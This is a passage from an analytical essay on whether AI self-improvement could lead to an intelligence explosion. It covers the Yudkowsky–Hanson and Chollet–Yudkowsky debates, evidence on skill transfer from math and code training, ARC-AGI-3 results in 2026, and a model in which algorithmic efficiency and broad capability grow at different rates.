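| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain |
| Researchers who aim at general AI work on architecture | They are a small group, and universities discourage the large projects that content requires |

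Hanson first argued from the history of innovation, in which most of the value comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, and innovations that help so widely are rare. He also said that AI's successes had mostly come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. He cited Lenat's view that EURISKO mainly lacked knowledge, though he admitted that CYC had a lot of knowledge and still did not learn fast.

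About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions that events had already tested. It rated Hanson slightly ahead, partly because computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. Readers disagreed with much of the scoring. One would also have given Hanson the point about the importance of human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. Another objected that Hanson had admired CYC and should have been surprised that one simple kind of network could learn so many skills. A third argued that researchers in 2008 would have got quite far on the hardware of the time if they had had today's research papers.

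Yudkowsky and Hanson both missed an important part of what happened. The Transformer is the kind of general architectural insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the measured gain in efficiency to it. But it became powerful by training on an enormous amount of existing human text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, and its advantage grew with computing power.

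### Chollet's case against an explosion

In 2017, two years before he published his definition, Chollet wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Chollet's essay has five main premises.

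**No intelligence is general.** Chollet based this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He wrote that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and useless for understanding the limits of AI. Almost all the problems it covers have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns.

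Yudkowsky's illustration is a biased coin. One program always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for one coin and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule, so that after *M* heads and *N* tails it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the program puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two-thirds. It can learn any fixed bias, but if the coin strictly alternates, it will keep predicting about one-half, while a person would spot the pattern. Each of these predictors is more general than the one before in any world where such patterns occur. By 2019 Chollet had conceded that the theorem's range of problems doesn't match our universe. He kept the more modest claim that human intelligence has a limited scope, which is compatible with machines having a broader one.

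**Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture.** Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and inferred that improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that every learner needs some experience but saw no reason it had to take decades. He noted that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had passed all human knowledge of the game in three days of self-play, and saw no strong reason an "AGI Zero" could not do the same with reasoning and science.

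**Chollet argued that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring exceptional power.** If it did, he said, people with very high IQs would already be running the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so differences between people are little guide to what a very different mind could do. He compared Chollet's argument to concluding that humans couldn't build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee couldn't.

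**Building AI takes a civilisation.** Chollet argued that no person could design an AI greater than themselves, and he saw no reason why a single AI could. Yudkowsky cited a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. The result suggests that people pool their intelligence inefficiently. But chess is a closed game with fixed rules, while AI research needs experiments and machines that one mind can't supply by thinking.

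**Self-improving processes run into bottlenecks.** Chollet wrote that science already builds on itself and still progresses only linearly. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, though that growth also drew on more people and more capital. He agreed that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear and blamed human bureaucracy. He also accepted that bottlenecks matter, and suggested that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast.

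The arguments about scope and bottlenecks give good reasons to doubt an unlimited intelligence explosion, but they don't prove it impossible. The premise about culture has held up best. Chollet wrote that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, and today's broadest AI systems got their breadth by training on that material.

### What is left of the small seed

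No general system has learned from scratch as AlphaGo Zero did. Language models get their breadth from human text and code. Developers first train them to predict this material, which gives them some ability in almost every subject people write about. After that, developers add methods closer to self-improvement, such as training a model on solutions that pass a test or letting it rewrite its harness.

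This makes it hard to defend the idea that the seed could be small. The LessWrong scorecard criticises Yudkowsky for thinking that a human-level mind could learn and run on a 2008 home computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine did start with very little code, but that code called a language model that had been very expensive to train. The narrow systems that did start small, from Samuel's checkers program to AlphaZero, did not become general.

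A system that starts with broader abilities could still be a seed for strong AI. A language model already has some ability in many subjects, so self-improvement would have to raise those abilities to human level in most of them, not extend a single skill such as chess to unrelated fields. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that a seed needs some intelligence to work with. Developers used human data because it was available and worked, which doesn't show that it is indispensable.

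### Whether practice in mathematics and code helps elsewhere

Self-improvement works best where a machine can check the answer, so much depends on whether training on mathematics and code also improves other abilities.

Including code in a model's initial training seems to improve its other abilities. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models trained with and without code. Adding code improved results by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 per cent on general knowledge, relative to training on text alone. The transfer is real but modest, and it came from code written by people.

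Later training on mathematics has had mixed effects on models' other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. The versions that imitated worked solutions often lost some general ability, while those trained by reinforcement, which tried out answers and were rewarded for correct ones, improved in other areas too. Imitation changed the model's internal workings much more, which may be why it damaged other skills.

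Absolute Zero, the system that sets its own programming tasks, gives the most direct evidence about a self-improvement loop. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that practice on these tasks raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Specialised coding models trained by reinforcement learning on human-chosen problems gained only 0.65 points. So self-improvement in one subject can carry over to another that the system hasn't practised, although a machine can check the answers in both. The models' earlier training had also included plenty of mathematics, so the practice may have taught them to use knowledge they already had.

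All of these models are small by current standards. Changes to a harness can also transfer, as AIDE²'s gains on weather forecasting showed. In that case, though, the underlying model stayed the same, and the task still had a numerical score to improve.

The most surprising transfer is to robots. Dong and colleagues describe 2026 evaluations in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, with their weights fixed, controlled robots directly through low-level commands. Earlier language models mostly chose from ready-made skills or wrote programs for a separate controller. If this ability came from general training, such training can produce abilities well beyond text. However, the evaluations don't establish whether the models were trained on robotics data, and the models' skill at handling objects still lags behind their other abilities.

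### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning rather than knowledge. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which Chollet thinks people are born with. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and said that failing it would show a near-total inability to adapt.

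ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from ARC Prize's results and Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models. The older ARC-AGI-2 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on that test.

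| Test | Earlier score | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

In eight months, AI models went from failing these games almost completely to winning most of them. A model can't do this by recalling facts. Anyone who argued from the March scores that language models can't learn in unfamiliar situations has to explain the November scores. For premise 5, this is the best evidence that recent progress extends beyond tasks such as coding.

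It is weaker evidence about how far that progress spreads. Developers knew what kind of test to expect. If they trained models on similar games, Chollet's formula would count that training as priors, and the same score would show less intelligence. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can learn small games with clear outcomes. Learning to manage a research group takes years, and the feedback is much harder to interpret.

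The rise is even weaker evidence about self-improvement. The models tested in November were new ones, not the March models. Companies had trained them using staff, chips and data as well as the older models' help, and the scores can't be used to tell how much each contributed. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative in one respect, because the model was the same in both. The difference came from the setup around it, which is the part that agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite. To connect the test with self-improvement, researchers would have to let an agent improve itself on other work and then see whether it learned new games faster.

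### When algorithms speed up and breadth does not

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research could accelerate without producing broader ability. They distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which matters in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise narrow capability, which leads to still better algorithms. Broad capability can rise or lag without affecting this feedback loop.

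What happens to broad capability depends on the *passthrough*, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Let E be the total strength of the feedback loops, so that algorithms accelerate by themselves if E is above 1. Let *p* be the percentage by which the passthrough itself changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call *p* a superelasticity. Broad capability accelerates by itself if

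E + *p* > 1

The condition comes from multiplying the growth rate of efficiency by the passthrough, which gives the growth rate of broad capability. If A is efficiency, its growth rate is proportional to A^(E − 1) and the passthrough is proportional to A^*p*. Their product is proportional to A^(E + *p* − 1), which rises as A grows only if the exponent is positive. The table sets E to 1.2, so the growth rate of efficiency rises in every row.

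| *p* | Growth rate of broad capability after efficiency has risen tenfold |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Twice as high |
| 0 | 58% higher |
| −0.2 | Unchanged |
| −0.5 | 50% lower |
| −1 | 84% lower |

A passthrough that keeps falling in this way also limits broad capability. If the passthrough starts at 1 and *p* stays at −0.5, even unlimited efficiency would multiply broad capability by at most e², or about 7.4. With *p* at −0.1, the limit would be a factor of about 22,000. A falling passthrough would stop a seed only if this limit were too low for it to reach general ability.

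The passthrough might fall because AI can surpass people at optimising algorithms using existing methods, while other practical skills need data that nobody has collected. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that this division is too simple, because a narrow acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check. It would therefore matter a great deal outside AI companies, and they consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one.

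For AI capability as a whole, their best guess is that the corresponding superelasticity is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount with each of many tenfold increases in training compute, which suggests that capability has also responded steadily to better algorithms. But that inference assumes that algorithms and compute raise capability in the same way, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question. The index is also built from benchmarks, so it can't show whether abilities that are hard to score have kept up.

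### A narrow system that learns how to learn

A narrow system might also discover something that makes it broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries only to raise its benchmark scores and finds an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates the model's weights during use. Such a model could learn a new job by doing it, as a person does, without its developers first collecting data for it. Cunningham and colleagues would call this a jump in passthrough, and Chollet would say that the system needs much less experience to learn each new skill.

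Self-improvement could plausibly lead to general ability because a better learning method is an algorithmic improvement, like a faster kernel, and the same search could find both. DeepMind's search for learning rules found one, Disco57, that works on games that weren't used to discover it. ARC-AGI-3 also gives developers a score that rewards fast learning, so a self-improving system could optimize for that score directly.

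However, a search finds such a method only if the method scores well, and most benchmarks test what a model can do when it is first deployed, not how much it has learned after a month in a job. Testing a new way of learning over months would also take months, unless short trials predicted the result. Even a fast learner needs feedback. In mathematics it can check its own work, but in medicine or management it would have to wait to see whether patients recover or projects fail, and no improvement in the algorithm would shorten that wait.
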